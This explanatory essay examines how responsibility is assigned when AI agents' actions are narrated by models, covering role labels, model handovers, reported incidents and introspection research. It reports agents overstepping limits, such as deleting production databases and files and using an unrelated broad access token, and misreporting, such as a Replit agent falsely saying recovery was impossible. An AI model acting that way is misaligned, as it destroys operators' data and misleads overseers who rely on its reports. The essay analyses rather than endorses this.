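# Who is responsible when one AI model explains what another did

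## The agent that acted, the model that explains, and the operator

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, searching the web or changing a database. Companies let agents work through long tasks with little supervision. Afterwards, somebody usually wants to know what happened, and the account they get often comes from a language model too, either the same model in a later session or a different one. The account tends to be in the first person ("I checked the backup, then I ran the script"), and most readers will assume that "I" refers to whatever did the work. That assumption is often wrong, and it does the most damage after an accident, when people want to know what went wrong and who should fix it.

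### Models, tool calls and transcripts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It produces one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats. The result depends on the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its context (the text it currently has as input). Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that each token comes from a separate computation, and that an engineer could pause the process between two tokens for any length of time without changing the output.

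Whole conversations work in much the same way. Programmers reach Anthropic's Claude models through an interface that is stateless by default, according to the company's *Using the Messages API*, so their software sends the full conversation again with every request. The model therefore receives a growing document, even though the exchange feels to the user like talking with one continuous partner.

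A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that a surrounding program, or harness, can execute. In a tool call, the model outputs the name of a tool and the details it requires, such as a command to edit a file and the file's location. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. At a developer conference, Hannah Moran of Anthropic said, "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Building effective agents* adds the condition that the model must direct its own process. If ordinary code fixes the path in advance, Anthropic calls the system a workflow.

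The acting agent is the model that took the actions in a run, together with its tools and instructions. A run is one continuous piece of agent work, from the instruction to the final state. The operator is the person or organisation that deployed the agent and set its task and permissions. The narrating model describes or explains the run, whether or not it took part.

Each run leaves a transcript, a text record of messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome with the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

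### Why "I" does not identify the actor

Messages in a conversation with a model carry role labels: "user" for the person's messages, "system" for standing instructions, and "assistant" for the model's turns. A label guarantees only a message's place in the conversation. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. Claude models up to version 4.5 also accept a prefill, which is text a programmer puts at the start of the model's next turn for the model to continue. Later versions reject prefills but still accept earlier assistant turns from any source.

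The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer is better protected. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes an encrypted signature on each block of reasoning, which lets the company's servers verify that Claude produced the block. The documentation describes no such signature for the ordinary text of an assistant turn, where sentences like "I deleted the file" appear.

A model may be unable to tell its own text from text that was inserted. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical texts in the assistant, user and system roles and asked 25 openly downloadable models who had written them. Seven models reliably claimed the text only when it was in the assistant role. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant role and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. Since the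 wording was the same in every role, and the model need not have generated any of it, even these seven models were relying on the role label. That is sensible for a system whose only record of its past is its context, but it gives the wrong answer whenever another model or a programmer has filled the assistant's turns.

Even if every label were accurate, the question of what "I" refers to would remain. Shanahan lists several candidates: the abstract model with its weights, the deployed process that serves many users at once, the instance serving one user, and a single conversation. He thinks speakers can move between these senses and nobody has to pick one. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five different answers, in which "I" stands for the weights, the instance, the model family, a goal or a preference. If training can install any of the five,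 a reader can't work out from the grammar what the pronoun refers to.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) goes further and argues that "I" does not refer to the model but takes on whatever meaning is likely in context. In one test, a model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, and a formatting instruction then reversed about a third of the verdicts. This is good evidence that framing can change first-person statements about consciousness, but weaker evidence about statements such as "I ran the script", which anyone can compare with a log. Under both Shanahan's tolerant view and this stricter one, a reader cannot tell from the pronoun alone which system acted.

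### Five arrangements in which actor and narrator come apart

The simplest case is a new session of the same model. A user closes the conversation in which an agent did its work, opens another and asks why the agent acted as it did. The weights are the same, but unless the software supplies a transcript or saved notes, the narrating model receives no information about the run beyond what the question contains. It may be able to inspect the files or databases the run left behind and work out what changed, much as a stranger could. Shanahan imagines a user who reproaches a model for a remark it made in another window, and observes that the model might reasonably deny having made it. Because the interface is stateless, the difference between "the same session" and "a new one" is whether some program sends the old text along.

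In other cases a different model takes over partway through a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks as the usual reasons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a fallback that ordinary users encounter. When an automated safety check flags certain requests, the app re-runs them on a less capable model in the same conversation. The app shows a notice of the switch and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The replacement stays for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so if the user later asks "why did you do that?", the model that answers may not be the one that did it.

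How much a successor receives from its predecessor varies widely. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through software-repair tasks and varied what the successor received: the full transcript, a summary by the outgoing or incoming model, or only the edited files. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one with the full transcript, it recovered 47% of the gap in success rate between the two in a pair of Claude models and 36% in a pair of GPT models. With only the edited files, it recovered 64% and 84%. A weaker model taking over from a stronger one did better with the transcript, keeping 50% of the stronger model's advantage in the Claude pair and 79% in the GPT pair, compared with 28% and 53% without it. What the predecessor wrote therefore affects what the successor does next, and an outcome after a handover can have causes in both models'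 work.

Even a "full" transcript may lack the reasoning. According to Anthropic, only the model that produced a block of reasoning and certain other models can read it, and the interface drops blocks that a successor cannot read. Switching from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the earlier reasoning, while switching the other way on Anthropic's own platform keeps it. When the reasoning is lost, the narrating model has only the actions and their results, so its account of the reasons is a guess.

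Even an ordinary answer can include one model's account of another's reasoning. Anthropic's interface has no setting that returns Claude's raw reasoning, but a programmer can request a readable summary, which a different model from the one doing the work writes. The documentation's sample text is in the first person ("I'll start with the simpler one"). The summarizing model works from the full reasoning, so it has more information than most models that explain what another did. However, the person reading the summary cannot compare it with the original, and the acting agent cannot correct the summary because it never receives it.

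A coordinating agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent, a separate agent with its own context, which adds another layer between the user and the work. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, an ordinary subagent starts without the coordinator's conversation and gets its assignment from a prompt the coordinator writes. Its tool calls and their results stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the coordinator, which may then summarise it for the user. Unless the coordinator checks the work, that message is its only evidence of how the work went. If the subagent wrote that all tests passed when it had skipped two of them, the coordinator can repeat the error with no sign of doubt. The subagent's full transcript is kept in a separate file, so an investigator who knows to look for it can learn more about the work than the coordinator did.

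In the last arrangement, the outside report, someone gives the logs after the run to a model that had no part in the work and asks it what went wrong. How much the model can establish depends on what the logging software kept. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, distinguish full traces, which include the instructions and context that each agent received at each step, from logs that hold only the agents' outputs. They examined 184 failures in an earlier collection of output-only logs and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably tell which agent and step were at fault. An output-only log shows the order of events but not what information an agent had when it acted, so an agent that ignored a warning looks the same as one that never received it.

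### Authorship, cause and answerability

A coordinating agent might report "I updated the settings and the service stopped" when a subagent made the change. This raises three questions.

Authorship refers to which system produced an action or piece of text. Here the coordinator wrote the sentence and the subagent changed the settings. Records can often settle this. Each response from Anthropic's interface names the model that produced it, and messages from inside a subagent carry an identifier that links them to the call that started it. Authorship is best checked in this data, because the prose may have passed through several models before reaching the reader.

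An outcome usually has more than one cause. The subagent changed the settings, but the coordinator's prompt may have named the wrong service, or the service may have had a fault that any change would have exposed. Chen and colleagues need a single answer for their tests, so they pick the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Under their rule, if a later checker was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the decisive failure is the checker's. This is a reasonable convention for debugging, but the earlier mistake is still a cause.

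Whoever is answerable for an action can properly be asked to justify it and put it right. An operator can be answerable for a command it neither typed nor foresaw, because it chose the agent, the task and the permissions. Logs help establish who is answerable, but they cannot settle the question, because it also depends on duties, contracts and law. An apology from the narrating model does not settle it either, because the model can write "I take full responsibility" without being able to restore lost records or pay for them.

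### An invented run

In this invented example, a company, the operator, asks an agent to clear out old test data. Before the run starts, an engineer at the company issues an access token, which works like a password and is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model produces. The token allows its holder to delete any of the company's databases.

1. The agent lists the databases that the access token opens.
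2. It mistakes the production database, which holds live customer records, for a test system.
3. It writes a script to delete that database.
4. It sends the script to a second model, whose assigned job is to check that deletions touch only test data.
5. The reviewing model approves the script.
6. The agent runs the script. The deletion is irreversible, and the company has no backup.

The company then gives the transcript to a third model, which had no part in the work, and asks for an incident report. The transcript contains the six steps, including the approval. It does not show who issued the access token or why its permissions were so broad, because that happened before the run began. The report opens, "I deleted the production database because I mistook it for a test system." This accurately describes the acting agent at steps 2 and 6, but it is false of the model that wrote it, and it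 leaves out the reviewing model and the engineer.

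## Agents that confessed: what the reported cases show

Several real incidents resemble the invented one. An agent deletes something valuable, its user asks why, and the agent replies with a paragraph blaming itself, which the user posts online. Reporters usually call this a confession, but it is a self-report, and some of it may be wrong even when the agent did cause the damage.

In an early case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people make software by chatting. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives, during a freeze when it was supposed to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked and called the deletion a catastrophic failure. It also told him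 that Replit could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

The false statement about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on the data. The agent made that statement in the same conversation in which it admitted fault. People tend to believe a human who confesses, partly because the person risks losing a job or going to prison. An agent loses nothing by writing "I panicked", so the admission is no reason to trust the rest of what it writes.

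### PocketOS: the agent, the founder and the hosting company

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and customer software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database. The next day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long statement on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

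By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of the system that PocketOS uses for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the company instructions. The whole process took nine seconds and deleted the volume, which held the production data.

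Crane then asked the agent why it had done this and quoted the answer, but doesn't say whether the question went to the same session. The answer mentions the mismatch and that nobody had requested a deletion. This suggests that the model still had the run in its context, though Crane's question could have supplied both facts. Some claims in the answer are much easier to check than others.

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it | Public evidence |
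|---|---|---|
| It deleted a volume without being asked | Railway's logs and the user's messages | Railway confirms the deletion; the lack of a request rests on Crane's word |
| Its rules forbade destructive git commands unless the user requested them | Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules | Crane considers the quoted rules consistent with both |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | The tool calls in the transcript | Crane's statement includes no list of tool calls |
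| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning written before the command | Only the agent's later statement |
| It wanted to fix the credential mismatch | Reasoning written before the command | Crane gives the same motive without showing the earlier reasoning |

The two claims about what the agent believed and wanted explain the deletion, but they have the weakest evidence. Railway's reply repeats the claim about motive, but Railway hosted the database, not the agent. Its logs could record that a deletion command arrived and which token came with it, but not what the sender was trying to achieve. It would take experiments, not an incident like this one, to settle whether a model can report its own earlier reasons at all.

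Even the agent's claim that it broke its rules is less certain than it seems. The rule it quoted concerns git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, but the command that deleted the volume was not a git command. The agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse than the git operations the rule lists. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it makes "I violated every principle I was given" a harsh judgement of the agent's own conduct rather than a fact someone could read off a log. Crane treated the statement as a factual finding, describing the text as "the agent on the record, in writing".

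The confession also leaves out the token. If Crane's account is right, searching unrelated files for this credential was one of the most serious things the agent did. The confession doesn't mention the backups either, or that Railway's API made the deletion without asking for confirmation. The agent may have had no information about the backups, but it had certainly used the token, since the command could not have worked without one.

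Crane and Railway agree that the credential was a Railway token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains, and that it could also delete production data. Crane blames the design, writing that Railway's tokens have no scopes (limits on what a token allows) and that "every token is effectively root", or has full powers. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. But he concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Crane was therefore wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, but had reason to blame the design, since it made it easy to create a dangerous token without realising it.

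Later retellings got agreed facts wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but Crane and Railway, the two parties in a position to know, both describe a Railway token. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) states that Anthropic operates Cursor. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, correctly lists Anysphere as Cursor's developer. This second mistake matters for assigning blame because it confuses the company that trained the model with the company that built the tool and wrote its standing instructions.

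The two sides differ most about the backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so both were lost. PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old copy, and its staff were rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back.

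Crane had good reason to think the data was lost, but was mistaken. Nothing the agent or the founder said on 25 April could have established how much damage the deletion had done, because that depended on copies neither of them could see.

Abdelwahab's reply also gives a cause that Crane's statement omits. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person had deleted through its website, but it erased the volume immediately when a program sent the same instruction through the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. An engineer who knew only the website could reasonably have expected any deletion to be reversible. Railway is not a neutral witness, since its reply also promotes its own tools for agents and Crane had already contacted lawyers. Still, a company has little to gain from inventing a flaw in its own product, so its admissions about the token screen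 and the missing delay are probably the most reliable evidence in the case.

### A script that followed 614 links

In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported the story from the post, which has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the deletion happened in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something.' Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files").

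The developer wanted the agent to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for trying out repairs. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the original project and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer matched 7,332 of them to the old mirror, leaving 48,218 unmatched.

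This time the agent wrote to the developer without being asked. When the script had finished, it told him, in Antipov's Russian version of the message, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The message came from the session that had done the work, and Craig could check the message's main claim by looking at the disk. The log, which the script wrote as it ran, is better evidence than anything the agent wrote afterwards, but it only counts deletions. The developer's own analysis separated the intended deletions from the unintended ones, and no outsider has confirmed the loss.

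"I broke something" is true but incomplete. It leaves out why the damage was so hard to undo: the deletion also reached the folder where git keeps the project's history, and Craig had no current copy on a remote server. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. Antipov adds a condition that neither the agent nor the developer controlled. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files its commands can reach, works on Windows only with an additional Linux component.

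### Incidents without a confession

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, a syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes were gone. He restored them from Dropbox's version history. Cross reports no explanation from Claude, and nobody has published which model Baude used or how it reached the files, so Cross leaves the cause open: Claude may have misread the instruction, its file tools may have had a bug, or its permissions may have been too broad.

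Cross drops that restraint a few paragraphs later, grouping Baude's case with PocketOS and the 48,000 files as examples of a "consistent" failure, in which the agent's idea of what is safe to touch does not match the real file system. This description fits the other two cases, but it is a guess about Baude's, where the cause could have been a bug in a file tool, which would be a different failure with a different remedy. If Claude had said "I misread your request," most readers would probably have considered the question settled, though the statement would have added no evidence.

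Sometimes the agent did not cause the damage. One developer publicly blamed Claude Code for wiping out uncommitted changes to a project every ten minutes, then traced the fault to one of their own tools, which was still running in the background. Claude Code had seemed the obvious cause because it had access to the same files.

In other cases a different session provides the explanation. A Reddit post from December 2025, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, describes a run of Claude Code that was supposed to clean up an old project and erased the user's personal files. The user gave the log to Claude, which replied in the third person. It quoted the command, pointed to the two characters at the end that stand for the user's home folder, and wrote that "the Claude Code instance" had included them accidentally. Anyone can check the command and those characters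 against the log, but "accidentally" is a guess, because the session that wrote it was working from the log of another session's run. This explanation is still more useful than the PocketOS confession, because it shows the evidence and distinguishes the session that wrote it from the one that deleted the files.

The two are harder to separate when a safety fallback changes the model partway through a conversation, as happened in August 2026. In the case Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a safety check had switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8 before the command that deleted the directory, and the switch may have contributed to the deletion.

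### How a generated text became a verdict

Crane's own title described the agent as confessing, and many newsrooms adopted the word. In the headline of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deletes the database "then confesses". Sherman (2026), in *The machines are rising*, called the text a "chilling admission of guilt". Gadget Review's *‘I Violated Every Principle’* went furthest, with a headline about a "confession of digital sabotage" and a comparison to a "digital sociopath explaining its crimes". Sabotage is deliberate, but the text it quoted describes a wrong guess about staging, which doesn't support the charge even if every word is true.

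Gadget Review also reported that the agent broke through several safety guardrails, but Crane complained that there were hardly any. The instruction against destructive commands was text in the model's context, and Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Railway's API did not require confirmation. A headline based on the confession presents the incident as disobedience, and the reader learns little about the lack of safeguards.

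Some of the reported apologies may not have been apologies. Tech.co's headline described the PocketOS agent as apologising, but the text Crane quotes expresses no regret beyond a remark that the agent should have asked first. The headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) likewise described Claude Code as apologising for the 48,000 files, but the words that made the story famous were a warning.

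Fadilpašić's subheading, "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", put the blame elsewhere. FAFO is slang for a reckless person getting what was coming. Within three days the PocketOS story took a similar turn in France, where Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (roughly, "It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that Crane was accusing his agent and the internet was siding against Crane. Both verdicts blame a single culprit, which leaves little room to consider a token screen that steered users towards excessive access or a sandbox that didn't run on the user's system.

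In the Reddit case, the verdict on the human was also partly machine-made. InternetUA quotes a comment, written by a bot that summarises long discussions, declaring that the community had reached a clear verdict against the developer for ignoring basic practice. The thread had drawn more than 1,400 replies in five days, so a reader could hardly have checked the summary against them. The PocketOS entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents also carries an "AI generated" label. That entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss" and is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery.

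Not all the coverage was like this. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* warned readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, has a lurid headline, but the article reports that the data had been restored. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* left the apology out of the headline and gave the technical cause, which tells a programmer what to look for.

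### The case for a prompt admission

An agent can still help by reporting an accident promptly. Craig heard about the damage from the agent as soon as the script ended, and the first advice was to stop. The script had already finished, but the files may still have been recoverable, because a deleted file can often be recovered until new data overwrites it. Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows's automatic snapshots, both of which work better the sooner someone tries them. In Cross's account, Baude had no such warning and found the loss by chance.

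Nick Davidov, a developer who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop, also learned of the damage from the agent. Futurism reports that the agent volunteered that it had made a mistake with the family's photos, and explained that its script had run a forced deletion on what it took for a separate, empty folder. People quoted the confessional opening ("I need to stop and be honest with you"), but the useful part was the name of the command and the kind of folder it had hit. With those details, a user knows what to search for and which backups to protect.

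Reporting quickly matters even more when a service sets a deadline. Under Railway's new rule, a customer has 48 hours to cancel a deletion, so an agent that immediately reports one leaves the customer nearly all of that time to act. If the agent also says that recovery is impossible, as Replit's did, the customer may waste that time. For the engineers who had to restore PocketOS's database, the missing volume's identifier, which was in the command, was more useful than the agent's opinion of its own conduct.

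## Can a model know why a run went as it did?

The incident report in the invented run gives a reason for the deletion: "because I mistook it for a test system." A narrating model could arrive at that reason in three ways. It could have access to the process that produced the act, so that part of the acting agent's computation at the time shapes the report. It could infer the reason from the transcript, for instance if the agent wrote "this looks like the test copy" before running the script. Or it could draw on general knowledge of how such systems fail. Stories about people confusing production and test databases are common, and a model trained on them can offer this explanation after barely reading the log.

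An explanation of a run could be worded the same way, and might be true, whatever its origin. But the origin matters when nobody can check the explanation, and it determines whether there is any point in asking the acting agent. A competent outsider can read the transcript and know how agents usually fail, so the acting agent has something to add only if it has access to the process that produced its actions.

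### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments that tested whether people could report what had changed their behaviour. In one, volunteers took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then repeated it. Those given a poor reason for repeating it learned faster and had weaker skin responses than those given a good one, as if they had decided that the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. In another, people's attitudes shifted after they wrote essays against their own views. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new attitude as the one they had held then.

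Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior using implicit theories about what usually causes what. When the real cause is obvious, the explanation is correct, but only "incidentally". As further evidence, they cited the resemblance between people's explanations and those of observers, who had no access to the people's thoughts. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that this comparison confounds the test. This is a good objection because a person with real access and an observer with a good theory will agree whenever the theory is right. Agreement is stronger evidence against access when both are wrong in the same way, since a person with access should have avoided the observer's mistake.

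In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some then justified their choice with features that only the face in their hand had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation made up to fit the facts rather than drawn from the process that produced the act.

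Listening more closely to an explanation does little to show whether it is about a real choice or a swapped one. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of the two did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. The real choice still seems to leave a trace. Some participants mentioned features missing from the photograph they were holding, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil measurements as evidence that people can register a swap without reporting it.

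### The argument for asking the acting agent

The usual reason for questioning the agent that did the work is that it was there. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some trace of the process that produced the action still exists when someone asks.
2. The model can put that trace into words.
3. The explanation it gives really does come from the trace.
4. Another model with the same transcript could not have worked out as much.

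Researchers call this kind of advantage privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, defines it as access to internal variables that are "not reliably recoverable from external behavioural analysis alone".

As a language model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent each token and its context at every layer of the network. When the model produces later tokens, it can draw on earlier activations through a mechanism called attention. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its own work can therefore access reasoning that it never wrote down.

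Here too, a new session makes little difference if the software resends exactly the same text. A model's activations follow from its weights and the preceding text, so the same model computes practically the same activations again, while a different model computes different ones. The original model also computes different activations if someone pastes a log into a new conversation, shortens it or leaves out the reasoning, because the text has changed. Any advantage in explaining the run therefore requires the same weights and the complete original context. Few arrangements in which one model explains another's run meet that condition.

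### Asking a model whether it meant a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides evidence from experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that such a trace can affect what a model reports. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word it brought to mind, but prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident, which was correct.

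Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activations for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the planted word. Lindsey made this pattern by recording the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. The visible conversation was unchanged, but the model now often accepted the word as intended and explained why it had come to mind. Injecting the same pattern after the planted word, during the question about intent, had no similar effect. Lindsey also injected patterns for unrelated words, to check that the effect depended on the match with the planted word and not just on the disturbance.

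Since the text was identical, the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations, which an outsider reading the transcript could not have used. This supports the idea that a trace of those activations survives and influences the model's report, at least across two short turns.

Lindsey's examples are much less encouraging about the model's explanation. The model had not chosen "bread", so any reason it gave for choosing the word was made up, much like the reasons people gave for preferring a face they had rejected. In one example, the model started to justify the word, then backed away because the justification was so strange. In another, it confidently gave a more plausible explanation.

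It is also somewhat unclear what the trace was. Lindsey describes possibilities ranging from a model that consults an earlier intention to one that works out afresh what it would probably have said. The injection may have made "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence. In that case the model was judging whether the word fitted, which is closer to inference than memory.

### Detecting that something happened, but not what

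In a more direct test, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that even their successful answers may contain invented details, such as calling the thought "overly intense".

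Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable answers, depending on the injection layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had had access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should at least have been related to it.

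Lederman and Mahowald also put the injected word in the model's own earlier turn, where it had said only "Ok." This raised how often Qwen correctly named the injected thought by up to 17.7 percentage points, and how often it detected one by at most 11.4. Their explanation is that the models detect a disturbance internally and then use other means to guess what it was.

An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper also argued that the models had "direct access" to the injection and did not merely infer it. Their evidence was that, at some layers, a model reported injections into itself much more often than injections into another model it had read about. In the current version, they explain why they lost confidence in this argument. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote a similarly long prompt about the model itself, the reports became rare there too.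 A gap remained in many settings when the prompt about another model was short, but the results depended so much on wording that they no longer base the claim on them. They still think the models can introspect in a limited way.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B frequently reported these concepts as injected thoughts. Even when they were offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from a change to their activations. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would be enough to explain the models' successes.

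Neither group could test Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders can't access their activations, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest how an agent's explanation could be partly grounded but mostly wrong. For example, an agent might write after an accident that it noticed something odd about the credentials just before it ran a command. It may have had an internal signal that something was unusual, but "the credentials" may have been a guess, like "apple".

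### Self-explanation compared with explanation by another model

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison for a narrating model, between a model trained to explain itself and a different model trained to explain it. In one task, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint at the end, such as "Hint: A". They then removed the hint, ran the question again and recorded whether the answer changed. An explainer had to predict how removing the hint would affect Qwen's answer.

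| Explainer of Qwen3-8B's answers | Predictions exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

With equal training, Qwen predicted its own behaviour much better than Llama did. But an operator who asks an ordinary agent why it did something is closer to the untrained case in the bottom row than to the trained one in the top row. Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although Li, Guo and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half. The trained Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour far more accurately than the untrained Qwen did. Training may have helped partly by teaching Llama what the task required, but an agent explaining an accident has had no such practice either.

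Another task from Li, Guo and colleagues makes the advantage look less like self-knowledge. The explainers had to describe what kinds of text activate particular features (patterns of activation) inside Llama-3.1-8B. On features left out of the training, a judge model scored Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100. Two close relatives did as well, with the older Llama-3-8B scoring 77.0 and an instruction-trained model 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The researchers found that explainers did better when their activations resembled the target's. For incident reports, this means that a closely related model might explain a run as well as the agent that carried it out, provided that it has the same material and the same training.

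Earlier comparisons give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It made better predictions than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model can, without any introspection, predict itself better than another model can, because the two may differ in their training data or in how they learn. In that paper's tests, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

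Some of what looks like introspection is inference from text the model can read. In an earlier experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks a model's next token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes the follow-up, in which the model's estimate tracked the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, and a different model could infer the temperature from the same text just as well. Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in tests where models predicted labels based on their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input matched the models' accuracy.

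Training can also produce a model that makes good decisions but explains them badly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight a character gave to each attribute. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with those choices (about 0.25). After much more training on choices alone, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

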